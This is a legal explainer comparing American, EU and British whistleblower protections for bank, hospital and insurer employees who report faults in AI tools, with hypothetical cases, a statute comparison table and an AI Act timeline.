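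Section 806 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX)* is better known but fits her case badly. It covers listed companies, the subsidiaries in their consolidated accounts, and their contractors. It protects employees who report only to a supervisor, but the report has to be about mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, or a breach of another federal law against defrauding shareholders. A report about a poor credit model does not qualify unless the bank knows that the model is wrong and uses its scores to understate expected loan losses.

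Even employees with a suitable complaint have struggled to use section 806. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis of a bill in Congress, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) note that the Labor Department dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many of them because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress extended the section to such subsidiaries in 2010. In 2024 the Supreme Court removed another obstacle by ruling in *Murray v. UBS Securities* that an employee does not have to prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

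The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gives stronger remedies to people who report breaches of securities law, including double back pay and the right to go straight to a federal court. But the Supreme Court decided unanimously that only people who have reported to the SEC can use these remedies, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018). The justices rejected a broader reading that would have covered people who reported only inside the company, as Vanatko (2018) explains for the Congressional Research Service. The law firm Goodwin warned in *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) that the decision could lead staff to skip internal reporting.

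An older law protects bank employees who report some dangers even when no law has been broken, but it does not cover internal reports. Under the section of the U.S. Code headed *Depository institution employee protection remedy*, an insured bank may not punish an employee for telling a federal banking agency or the Attorney General about gross mismanagement, abuses of power, or substantial and specific dangers to the public's health or safety. An employee who is punished has two years to sue. If the loan officer told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency that managers had ignored a broken model for a year, she could argue that this was gross mismanagement. She could not use this section if she had told only the model risk team, the CFPB or a state banking department, because it lists none of them.

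The loan officer is therefore legally safer if she reports a concern about a lawful but badly run model to a federal supervisor before telling the people at the bank who could fix it. Banks that want to hear first can promise more protection than the law requires, and some do, but an employee may reasonably prefer a right she can enforce in court.

### The ward nurse

At the hospital, a note-writing tool lists discontinued medicines as current. In such cases, employment lawyers most often mention the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly sends the government a false bill. It also protects staff who try to stop false bills, including by complaining inside the hospital. *AI in Healthcare* (2025), by the law firm K&L Gates, gives the example of an AI test that labels normal results as abnormal. Doctors may then order unnecessary further tests, and the hospital may bill Medicare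 for them.

"Knowingly" includes recklessness, but a hospital that bills in good faith on the basis of a faulty result has not committed fraud. Once a laboratory technician has reported the fault in writing, the hospital will find it much harder to claim that it didn't know about the fault when it sent later bills. This gives the written report force, but may also make it unwelcome to a nervous manager. It does little to help the ward nurse, because an outdated blood thinner on a medicine list endangers the patient without necessarily changing the bill.

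The Occupational Safety and Health Act looks more promising. K&L Gates suggests that it may protect a technician who reports that inaccurate cancer results put a patient at risk. But a rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the Act, weighs against that reading. OSHA requires complaints to other agencies to relate to conditions at the workplace, as distinct from complaints "touching only upon general public safety and health". The paragraph on complaints to employers, reproduced in FindLaw's *Complaints under or related to the Act*, likewise refers to occupational safety and health. A law firm that advises employers has good reason to err towards assuming that a worker is protected, but a nurse who relied on its example could find that the Act does not cover the complaint.

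The Act applies to AI faults that endanger staff. If software underestimates how sick a ward's patients are, for example, and a nurse has to lift heavy patients alone, that is a workplace hazard she can complain about to management. The main difficulty is the deadline. An employee has 30 days after the retaliation to file with OSHA, according to a Vermont Department of Labor fact sheet. The median employer in NAVEX's data took 28 days to close a case, so a nurse who waited for human resources to investigate her demotion might have two days left to file. Twenty-two states run their own schemes for private employers, with their own deadlines, and a nurse covered by one can file under both the state and federal schemes. Under the federal Act, only the Secretary of Labor can take the employer to court.

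Hospitals that receive federal grants, as many research hospitals do, fall under a statute for federal contractors and grantees that Gitau and colleagues hold up as a model. It protects staff who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law has been broken, and it covers internal reports. However, the recipient must be responsible for investigating or addressing misconduct, so a report to the charge nurse might not count. It is also unclear whether the statute applies to hospitals that receive ordinary Medicare payments but no grant.

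State law can be much simpler. Section 1278.5 of California's Health and Safety Code forbids a hospital to retaliate against a nurse, doctor or other health worker who complains about the quality of care to the hospital, its accreditor or a government agency. The worker does not have to identify a broken law. If the hospital punishes her within 120 days of the complaint, the law presumes that the complaint was the reason unless the hospital shows otherwise. The ward nurse's report about the medicine lists would easily fit this section. New York's law for health workers, section 741 of its Labor Law, protects them only if the poor care they report breaches a law, rule or regulation.

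A nurse who refuses to follow an alert, as Adam Hart did in Nevada, has made a clinical decision, and a law that protects complaints may not cover the refusal alone. In California, the safest course would be to refuse and then file an incident report the same day, giving the reason. The report would bring the nurse under section 1278.5 and start the 120 days.

The privacy rules under HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, contain an exception for staff who use patients' records as evidence. An employee who believes in good faith that care at the hospital endangers patients may disclose the relevant records to a health oversight agency, an accreditor such as the Joint Commission, or her own lawyer. The exception doesn't cover disclosures to a newspaper or to the company that built the tool, although the hospital can often share records with a vendor under its contract.

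K&L Gates cites *Sloan v. Verily Life Sciences*, a case still pending in December 2025, in which a former executive alleges that the company retaliated after he reported that its AI systems used patients' data without authorisation. This is a conventional whistleblower case because the law forbids the conduct he describes. He would have a weaker claim if he had reported a tool that handled the same data lawfully but gave dangerous advice.

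### The insurer's nurse reviewer

The reviewer at the health insurer suspects that a tool misreads stroke patients' records and recommends denying them rehabilitation. The consumer-finance Act does not cover insurance, so she lacks the loan officer's best protection. If her employer or its parent company is publicly listed, Sarbanes-Oxley protects her, but only for reporting fraud or breaches of SEC rules.

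Section 1558 of the Affordable Care Act is the federal protection written with health insurance in mind. It covers reports to the employer, the federal government or a state's attorney general, and it protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation. Employees have 180 days to complain to the Labor Department about retaliation. The section does not cover reports to state insurance commissioners, who regulate insurers and would be the obvious people to tell.

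The section's main limit is that the report must concern Title I of the Act. Title I contains most of the rules for private health insurance, including bans on refusing people with existing illnesses and on discriminating by race, sex, age or disability, and a duty to run a fair appeals process. A mistaken refusal does not obviously breach any of these. If the insurer's policy covers rehabilitation and its software misreads a record, the insurer has broken its promise to one patient, which is usually a matter of contract or state law. The reviewer would be in a stronger position if she reported that the insurer ignored evidence patients sent with their appeals, or that the tool treated disabled patients worse than others with the same needs.

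Title I also has little to do with Medicare Advantage, the private plans that Medicare pays for, which operate under separate rules. A reviewer who works on those plans could use the False Claims Act if the insurer is lying to Medicare about how it makes decisions. The statute for federal contractors might also help her, because the insurer has a contract with the government.

### General state laws

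Debevoise names two state laws, one in California and one in New York, as likely grounds for a claim by someone dismissed after raising concerns about AI. They differ on the point that matters most to this reviewer.

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe they are disclosing a breach of a federal, state or local law or regulation. A report to a manager counts. California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that a report counts even if the employer already knew about the problem, which would help the second or third person to complain about the same tool. Reporting a danger to the public is not enough unless the employee also has reasonable cause to believe that it involves a breach of the law.

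New York removed that condition in January 2022. Section 740 of its Labor Law now protects an employee who reports conduct she reasonably believes is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Before the change, she had to show an actual breach of the law that also created such a danger. She must still try in good faith to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when the danger is imminent. Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception among states, most of which protect only reports of illegal conduct.

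New York's law would suit reports about the stroke patients and the wrong medicine lists. A fault in a tool that handles thousands of records endangers many patients at once, which helps to answer an employer who argues that one patient's treatment is not a matter of *public* health. The change does not help the loan officer, because an unfair credit score does not threaten anyone's health or safety.

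Where the law protects only reports of illegal conduct, new rules on AI extend protection to people who report breaches of them. Since 2025, California has required that a licensed doctor or other qualified professional, not an AI tool, make any decision to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. A reviewer there who reports that doctors approve the tool's refusals in batches without opening the files is now reporting a breach of state law, so section 1102.5 covers her. According to K&L Gates, an executive order of December 2025 is intended to override state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. If a state rule on AI no longer applies, people who would have reported breaches of it lose that protection, even if the whistleblower law has not changed.

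| Law | Who can use it | Must the conduct break a law? | Does an internal report count? | Time to act after retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Staff of listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Yes, fraud or an SEC rule | Yes | 180 days |
| Dodd-Frank, securities provisions | People who have reported to the SEC | Yes, securities law | No | Up to six years in most cases |
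| Consumer Financial Protection Act | Staff who work on consumer financial products | Yes, consumer-finance law | Yes | 180 days |
| Federal law for bank employees | Staff of insured banks | No | No | Two years |
| False Claims Act | Staff of organisations that bill the government | Yes, false bills | Yes | Three years |
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | Most private-sector staff | No, but it must concern a hazard at work | Yes | 30 days |
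| Federal contractor and grantee law | Staff of contractors and grantees | No | Yes, if made to someone responsible for misconduct | Three years |
| Affordable Care Act, section 1558 | Employees generally | Yes, Title I of the Act | Yes | 180 days |
| California Health and Safety Code, section 1278.5 | Health workers in hospitals and similar facilities | No | Yes | General state limits |
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | Yes, almost any law | Yes | General state limits |
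| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and contractors | No, a danger to public health or safety is enough | Yes | Two years |

### Rewards and the 120-day window

Some laws also provide rewards for people who report, and the amounts vary widely. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15% and 30% of what the case recovers. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, calculates in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* that whistleblowers' tips led to about 70% of the money the United States recovered in civil cases between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion. Banking regulators can pay up to 25% of a penalty, with a maximum of $100,000. On a $10 million penalty, an SEC award would be between $1 million and $3 million, while a banking regulator's could not exceed $100,000.

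The Justice Department's pilot programme, which began in 2024, pays whistleblowers a share of the assets the government seizes in certain criminal cases. It also gives companies a reason to act quickly on internal reports. According to Debevoise, a company can qualify for a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it if it reports the misconduct as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after it receives an internal complaint. The company can qualify even if the employee reports to the department first, but it must also meet the department's other conditions, such as cooperating with prosecutors.

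The awards give staff a reason to go straight to prosecutors, but the programme also lets an employee give her company a chance to respond first without losing her eligibility for a reward. If she reports internally and then goes to the department within 120 days, it treats her information as if it had arrived on the day she told her employer. The SEC has a similar rule.

An employee who reports internally before going to the SEC may give up some protection against retaliation. Suppose a compliance analyst at a listed bank discovers that executives have falsely told investors that a person reviews every account the AI system freezes. She reports it to the legal department on 1 March, and the bank dismisses her on 10 April. She can still report to the SEC until 29 June and claim an award as if she had done so on 1 March. But Dodd-Frank does not cover her dismissal, because it happened before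 she went to the SEC. She would have to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley and complain to the Labor Department by 7 October. If she had written to the SEC on the same day as the legal department, she could have used both laws.

A careful lawyer would therefore tell her to report to her employer and the agency at the same time, and an employer that wants to hear first has to persuade her to go against that advice. Most AI faults don't raise this issue, because there is no fine or seized money for an agency to share. A nurse who reports a faulty medicine list, for example, would get no award. Rewards matter mainly for reports of false statements and false bills, where the employer is also more likely to have something to hide.

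Prosecutors also consider how a company manages AI when they decide whether to charge it and what penalty to seek. Under the Justice Department's guidance on evaluating compliance programmes, they ask how the company uses AI, whether it has assessed the risks, and what controls it has to test, monitor and constrain its systems, according to Debevoise. They also ask how quickly the company can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with its values, and whether it protects people who report misconduct. These questions apply to companies already under investigation and create no duty for anyone else. A bank with a dated log of staff reports and the correction made after each one would have a good answer to the question about speed.

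It is harder to say how much weight prosecutors now give these questions. In March 2026, Debevoise wrote that the administration had generally reduced enforcement but had made AI a priority. The SEC had set up a unit for fraud involving new technologies, and its examiners planned to check whether firms' claims about AI were accurate. But it had become less active against companies whose confidentiality agreements discourage staff from contacting it, though the rule against such agreements remains. Debevoise notes that the time limit for bringing fraud cases will outlast the present administration, so a future one could take up a complaint that this one ignored.

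### Laws written for AI

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the first prominent state law for AI whistleblowers, does not cover staff at banks, hospitals or insurers. It took effect at the start of 2026, as Bloomberg Government reports in *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The law applies to developers of the most powerful models. At those companies, it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

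SB 53 also sets a very high threshold for harm. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, the harm must also come from a short list of causes, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A sepsis alert that missed cases and contributed to 60 deaths across a hundred hospitals would probably not qualify. The law does stop developers from using contracts to silence covered staff, but that protection does not extend to hospital nurses or bank analysts.

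The main federal proposal, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is much broader. Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons introduced it in May 2025 as S.1792, and the House has a matching bill, H.R.3460. Much of the argument for it came from AI developers' own staff. According to Sayidali and colleagues, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. But the bill would also cover banks, hospitals and insurers, because it defines "employer" as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work. It would protect their contractors and former employees too.

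The bill covers reports about two kinds of "AI violation". One is a breach of federal law in the development, deployment or use of AI. The other is a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. Staff can report to a supervisor, a colleague with the power to investigate, a regulator or a member of Congress. The Institute for Law & AI considers the protection for reporting dangers that break no law to be the bill's most important feature.

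The ward nurse would probably gain the most from the bill, since a tool that misstates patients' medicines is a danger to health. The insurer's reviewer could argue the same about stroke patients. The bill's protection for reporting illegal conduct would help her less, because it covers only federal law and states do most insurance regulation. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to include state laws on AI, though they are mainly concerned with researchers at developers. The loan officer would gain little, because unfair scores are not a danger to safety or health and the law already protects her if she reports a breach of consumer-finance law.

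The words "failure to appropriately respond" could cause trouble even for the nurse. Gitau and colleagues object that she would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and that an employer could cite any response, however feeble, as a defence. Among people who work beside an AI system, the first to notice a fault usually reports it before the employer has had any chance to respond, so there may be no failure yet to report. A court might read the bill generously, but as worded, it gives a stronger claim to a nurse who repeats an ignored warning than to the one who first gave it. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues suggest, would solve this.

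The bill also excludes any "common commercial product" with AI embedded in it, such as a word processor. A hospital could argue that this describes its electronic records system, including the sepsis alert. The nurse might reply that the exclusion is tied to a term that does not appear in one of the bill's definitions of AI, which covers a set of techniques, such as machine learning, that approximates a cognitive task. An employee would have to decide whether to speak up before lawyers settled the question.

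Anyone who wins under the bill would get her job back, double back pay and her legal costs. An employer could not use an arbitration clause to keep the case out of court. The bill has no reward scheme, as Tech Policy Press notes in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. It allows up to six years to sue in most cases, but the employee would first have to complain to the Labor Department under the procedure in an aviation safety law, which has a 90-day deadline. Unless Congress clarifies this, someone who waited a year could be too late. Gitau and colleagues point out that the bill would not protect staff who refuse an order they believe is unlawful, or cover disclosures to the public. It also doesn't list reports to the tool's developer as protected disclosures.

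The bill has not become law. It went to a Senate committee in May 2025, and in June 2026 Grassley and Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. POGO (2026) reported in September that the House had passed its version of the defence bill by 216 votes to 212, but that a 50–46 vote to bring the Senate's version to the floor had failed. Negotiators could work from the Senate committee's text instead, so senators might never vote on amendments proposed for the floor.

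Another proposal, the Great American AI Act, would do less for these employees. Section 113 of the June 2026 discussion draft contains a whistleblower provision, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, one of the draft's sponsors, describes its anti-retaliation rules as requirements for frontier AI companies. The draft would also restrict state action on AI for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

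The other proposal, from October 2026, would protect people who report wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). The commission has no general authority over banks or most non-profit hospitals, and only a limited role in insurance. It has authority over most software companies, so the bill could protect an engineer at the vendor who knows the hospital's note-writing tool is faulty, but not the nurse who found the mistake.

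## What European and British law requires

The European Union (EU) has a single whistleblower law for banks, hospitals and insurers, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive. It sets minimum rules that each member state has to write into its own law, so a nurse in Lyon, for example, relies on a French statute.

The Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, including financial services, product safety, public health, consumer protection and personal data. Like most American laws, it does not protect someone who reports only that a lawful system works badly. But the list is long, and an employee needs only reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and that the Directive covers it. She can also report conduct that obeys the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. For example, if a rule required a doctor to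 review every refusal, an insurer whose doctors approved refusals without reading them might be defeating the rule's purpose.

### Internal channels and deadlines

Private employers with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel. Banks and insurers must have one whatever their size, because the threshold does not apply to firms under EU financial services law. Public bodies need one too, though a state may exempt those with fewer than 50 workers. A private clinic with 30 staff may therefore have no channel, unless its government requires one because of the risk to public health.

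An employer must open the channel to its own workers and may open it to others, such as suppliers' staff. Protection from retaliation also covers contractors, trainees, volunteers, job applicants and former employees, as well as colleagues or relatives who might suffer because of the report.

A nurse can also report a breach at another organisation she deals with through work, which could include the company that built the hospital's software. But the Directive protects reports to her employer, to a public authority or, in some circumstances, to the public. A message to the developer's helpdesk does not clearly count as any of these. She would be safer telling the hospital and letting it contact the developer.

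Suppose she reports on 1 March that the note-writing tool lists discontinued medicines as current. The hospital must acknowledge her report by 8 March and assign an impartial person or department to follow it up. Within three months of the acknowledgement, so by 8 June at the latest, it must tell her what it has done or plans to do, and why.

These deadlines are for answering the nurse, and the Directive sets none for fixing the tool. The hospital could meet both deadlines and still lose the evidence, because some developers delete their logs after 30 days.

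The hospital must keep the nurse's identity from everyone except the staff authorised to handle reports, unless she explicitly agrees or the law requires disclosure in an official investigation or court case. The same applies to any detail from which someone could work out who she is. This could hamper the technical work, because an engineer needs the exact time of an output to find it in the logs, and on a small shift the time may identify her. The hospital can solve this by asking for her consent or by authorising one engineer to handle reports.

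Each state decides whether employers have to accept anonymous reports. Someone who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection as anyone else.

### Going outside and proving retaliation

An employee can go straight to a public authority. The Directive requires states to encourage internal reporting first where it would work and the employee sees no risk of retaliation, but she does not have to report internally first. The authority has seven days to acknowledge her report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. An authority that receives a report outside its powers must pass it to the right one and tell her. This helps with AI, because she may not know whether a faulty tool is a matter for the medical device regulator, the data protection authority or another body.

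The conditions for going to the press are stricter. An employee must usually have reported to an authority, not just internally, and the authority must have failed to take appropriate action in time. She can go public at once if she reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She can also do so if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because it is colluding with her employer.

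The Directive's rule on proof is probably its greatest benefit to employees. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court must presume that the harm was retaliation. The employer then has to prove that it had justified grounds for its actions. In a case like Traci Eto's at Mayo Clinic, the hospital would have to justify laying off the employee during her medical leave. The retaliation that states must ban includes poor appraisals, the non-renewal of a temporary contract and blacklisting across an industry.

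An employee keeps her rights under the Directive even if a confidentiality agreement, a supplier's contract or any other agreement forbids reporting. She is also not liable for revealing trade secrets if she had reasonable grounds to think this necessary to expose a breach. The Directive does not change the rules on medical confidentiality, however, so a nurse should still remove patients' details where she can.

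How well the Directive works depends on national law. In their guide to the Directive and AI, Koivula and Koch, who work for the Future of Life Institute and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, report that every member state had adopted a law to implement it by July 2025. But a 2024 European Commission report found that several states needed to cover more types of breaches or strengthen their protection against retaliation.

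### Article 87 and the postponed rules

Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, applies the Whistleblower Directive to anyone who reports an infringement of the Act. It took effect on 2 August 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that this year's amendments did not change Article 87.

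National whistleblower laws may take time to include the AI Act, as Koivula and Koch warned. If a country's statute lists the laws it covers and leaves out the AI Act, an employee there might have to persuade a court that Article 87 of the Act protects them anyway.

Most of the duties whose breach staff at a bank or hospital might report do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems when it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 87 took effect. High-risk systems are those used for listed sensitive purposes, such as credit scoring, or in regulated products, such as medical devices. Lawmakers said the main reasons for the postponement were delays in the technical standards and in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

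| Rules in the AI Act | Apply from | Something staff could report |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI; support for employees' understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 | An insurer uses AI to infer call-centre workers' emotions from their voices |
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Mostly a matter for the developer's own staff |
| Transparency about AI and AI-made content | 2 August 2026 | A bank's chatbot passes itself off as a person |
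| Marking of AI-made content by systems sold before August 2026; ban on AI that makes intimate images without consent | 2 December 2026 | Mostly a matter for the developer's own staff |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, including credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance | 2 December 2027 | A bank ignores the developer's instructions for its credit model |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 | A hospital gives nobody the job of overseeing its sepsis alert |

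A bank employee who reports today that a credit model is inaccurate is therefore not reporting an infringement of the AI Act. Some systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even after 2027. The list of high-risk uses excludes software that detects financial fraud. For private health insurers, it covers risk assessment and pricing but does not mention claims, so the claims tool that misreads stroke patients' records may never be high-risk. A sepsis alert will be high-risk only if it counts as a medical device that an outside body has to assess.

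The high-risk rules also exempt systems that were on the market before the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A system qualifies for the exemption if the first unit of its type and model went on sale or into use in the EU before the start date. If a developer starts selling a credit model in November 2027, a bank could buy the same model in 2029 and still be exempt. A loan officer would have no easy way to find out when the model first went on sale.

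The Directive softens this a little. It protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe that their report was within its scope, so someone who makes an honest mistake about a date may still be protected. It also covers breaches that are "very likely to occur", so an employee could perhaps report in the autumn of 2027 that her bank was plainly going to break the rules in December.

The duties already in force cover few of the faults that staff notice. Angene (2026), in *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, advises employers that the new transparency rules require them to label deepfakes, and AI-written texts on matters of public interest that no human editor has reviewed. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on listed high-risk systems. This right formally began in August 2026, but it is doubtful that anyone can use it until the rules defining those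 systems apply.

The same amendments weakened employers' duty to teach staff about AI. Employers used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had a sufficient understanding of it. Now they have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A nurse could report that her hospital had done nothing, but a complaint about poor training would be harder to make.

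### Other EU laws that apply now

Staff can often describe an AI fault as a breach of an older law that the Directive already covers, such as one on product safety, consumer protection, personal data or information security. The European Commission made this point when it launched its AI reporting tool, according to the Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025).

Data protection law is the most useful of these for the invented cases. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take reasonable steps to correct errors. A medicine list that shows a discontinued blood thinner as current is inaccurate personal data, as is a summary that lists a missed payment that never happened, or a file that wrongly records that a stroke patient walks unaided. An employee who reports, with examples, that the hospital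 is recording false information about its patients has a better legal position than one who reports that the AI is unreliable.

The loan officer's complaint is harder to fit, because a low score is a prediction and may not be false. However, the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. If her bank refuses applicants because of their scores and gives them no way to have a person reconsider, she can report that. The Directive also lists laws on consumer credit, banking supervision and insurance, as well as safety rules for products and medical devices, which may cover a hospital's sepsis alert years before the high-risk rules do.

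### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission opened a reporting tool for the AI Act on 24 November 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems*, 2025). Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose models. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports in any EU language, and the Office can ask questions through a secure inbox without knowing the person's name.

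According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), the AI Office aims to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to tell the reporter within 14 whether the case is within its powers. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Until August 2026, the Directive did not automatically protect reporters, so they had to rely mainly on the Office's confidentiality (Pingen, 2026).

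The AI Office's reporting tool will seldom help a nurse or loan officer, because the office supervises only some AI systems. These include products whose maker, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. If a hospital's note-writing software and the language model inside it come from unrelated companies, national authorities supervise the software. The office also does not supervise AI in regulated products such as medical devices, or systems that banks and insurers provide as part of their financial services.

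If ward staff instead use a chat assistant made by the company that developed the model, the AI Office can supervise that company. The hospital remains under its national authority, because the Office's powers extend to a deployer only if it belongs to the same group as the maker. A nurse who wanted to report the assistant might not qualify to use the tool. The Commission describes it as being for people professionally connected to providers, the EU's word for developers, but on its *AI Act Complaints Tool* page it describes the same channel as open to people connected to "providers or deployers".

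Anyone can use the complaints tool, including patients and customers, but they have to give their name. The tool covers only systems that the AI Office supervises. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, explains how the two tools differ. The Commission's pages on the tools give no figures for how many people have used them.

Most staff at banks, hospitals and insurers will need to report to a national authority. This is normally the financial supervisor for high-risk AI in financial services and the medical device regulator for AI in medical devices. Reports about inaccurate personal data go to the data protection authority. Anyone may also complain to a national authority about an infringement of the AI Act, but the Act sets no deadline for an answer. Employees should say that they are reporting under their country's whistleblower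 law, which entitles them to feedback.

Staff may have difficulty finding the right authority. The AI Act's rules on national authorities have applied since August 2025, but in July 2026 lawmakers still cited delays in setting up those authorities as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had not named a body to receive protected disclosures about AI, although its Protected Disclosures Commissioner could take them.

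### British law

Britain left the EU before the Directive's deadline and has not adopted the AI Act. Its main whistleblower law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, protects workers who reasonably believe that their report is in the public interest and concerns one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include crimes and breaches of legal obligations, as well as danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no one has broken a law.

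The ward nurse and the insurer's nurse reviewer could rely on the health and safety category without knowing anything about AI regulation. The loan officer would have to point to a legal obligation, perhaps under discrimination law or the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

British law, unusually, also protects a worker who reports a failure to another organisation that she reasonably believes is mainly responsible for it. A nurse could therefore write directly to the company that built the note-writing tool. She would still have to take care with patients' records, and the company would have no duty under the 1998 Act to reply.

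Reports to a regulator must meet a higher standard. The worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, and must report to a regulator that the government has listed for that subject, such as the Care Quality Commission for health care in England. Reports to the press must meet further conditions.

The Act gives employees less help with proof than the Directive does. An employee who says she was dismissed for reporting wins only if the report was the main reason, and there is no general presumption in her favour. She has a better chance if the employer did something short of dismissal, such as refusing her a promotion, because the report need only have had a material influence on the decision. Compensation is not capped. A dismissed employee can also ask the tribunal, within seven days, to order that her pay continue until the hearing.

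The 1998 Act does not require employers to have a reporting channel, but financial regulators do. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires banks and building societies with more than £250 million in assets, and most large insurers, to run one that accepts anonymous reports. These firms must also appoint a non-executive director as "whistleblowers' champion", report to the board at least once a year and tell staff that they can also go to the regulators.

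The FCA's rules on whistleblowing channels cover more kinds of report than the law protects, including breaches of a firm's own policies and behaviour likely to harm its reputation or finances. If a bank's policy requires it to investigate unexpected results from a model and nobody does, a loan officer can use the channel even if no law has been broken. However, the 1998 Act may not protect her from dismissal.

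In 2018 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify someone who had reported concerns in an anonymous letter.

NHS hospitals in England appoint Freedom to Speak Up guardians to help staff raise concerns. The role followed a 2015 review by the lawyer Robert Francis, who had led the inquiry into deaths and neglect at Stafford Hospital. A guardian listens, finds the person who can act, and checks that the worker receives an answer, but does not investigate. This helps a nurse who doesn't know whether to report a bad AI summary to IT, the pharmacy or the safety team, even if the guardian knows nothing about software.

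The National Guardian's Office, which trained and supported the guardians, counted 32,167 cases brought to them in 2023–24, up from about 25,000 the year before. Just under a fifth involved patient safety or quality of care, and more involved behaviour between colleagues. Like NAVEX's figures, these have no separate category for faults in AI systems. In July 2025 the government accepted Penny Dash's recommendation, made in her review of England's patient safety bodies, to close the office. Hospitals were to keep their own guardians, but without the national office it may be harder to compare what staff report in different places.

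The latest changes to British law do little for people who report AI faults. Since April 2026, the Employment Rights Act 2025 has explicitly made a report of sexual harassment a protected disclosure. The Act will also extend the deadline for tribunal claims from three months to six, once ministers bring that part into force.

An American employee has some advantages over a European one. She may receive a share of a fine, and some states, such as New York, protect reports of danger about as broadly as Britain does. But she first has to find a statute that fits her employer, her complaint and the person she told, and she may have only 30 days to use it. A bank employee in the EU has one main law, a reporting channel that her employer must provide and a court that presumes retaliation. She also has less reason to go to a regulator before her employer, since the Directive protects both reports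 equally. If a dangerous tool breaks no rule, however, a British nurse who reports it is better protected than an EU employee and most American ones.

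## How reports reach developers and regulators, and what they add

The laws that protect employees who report a fault mostly don't require the employer to tell anyone else about it. Suppose the health insurer in the earlier example checks its reviewer's complaint, finds that 15% of the claims tool's denials were wrong, and goes back to having staff read each file before a denial. Its own patients are now safer, but other insurers that bought the same tool may still be wrongly denying treatment, and they may not find out unless somebody tells the developer or a regulator.

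### Telling the developer

Reports usually reach the developer through its support desk. Contracts commonly let only a few named people open a support request, usually in the customer's IT department, so the finding has to pass through someone who never saw the files involved. Support desks also tend to rank requests by how much a problem disrupts the customer's work, so a crash comes first, while a tool that runs smoothly but misreads medical records may get the lowest priority.

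If the tool runs on another company's language model, the support desk may not be able to fix the fault. It would have to send its own request to the model's developer, which has no contract with the insurer and may not have kept a copy of the text the model misread.

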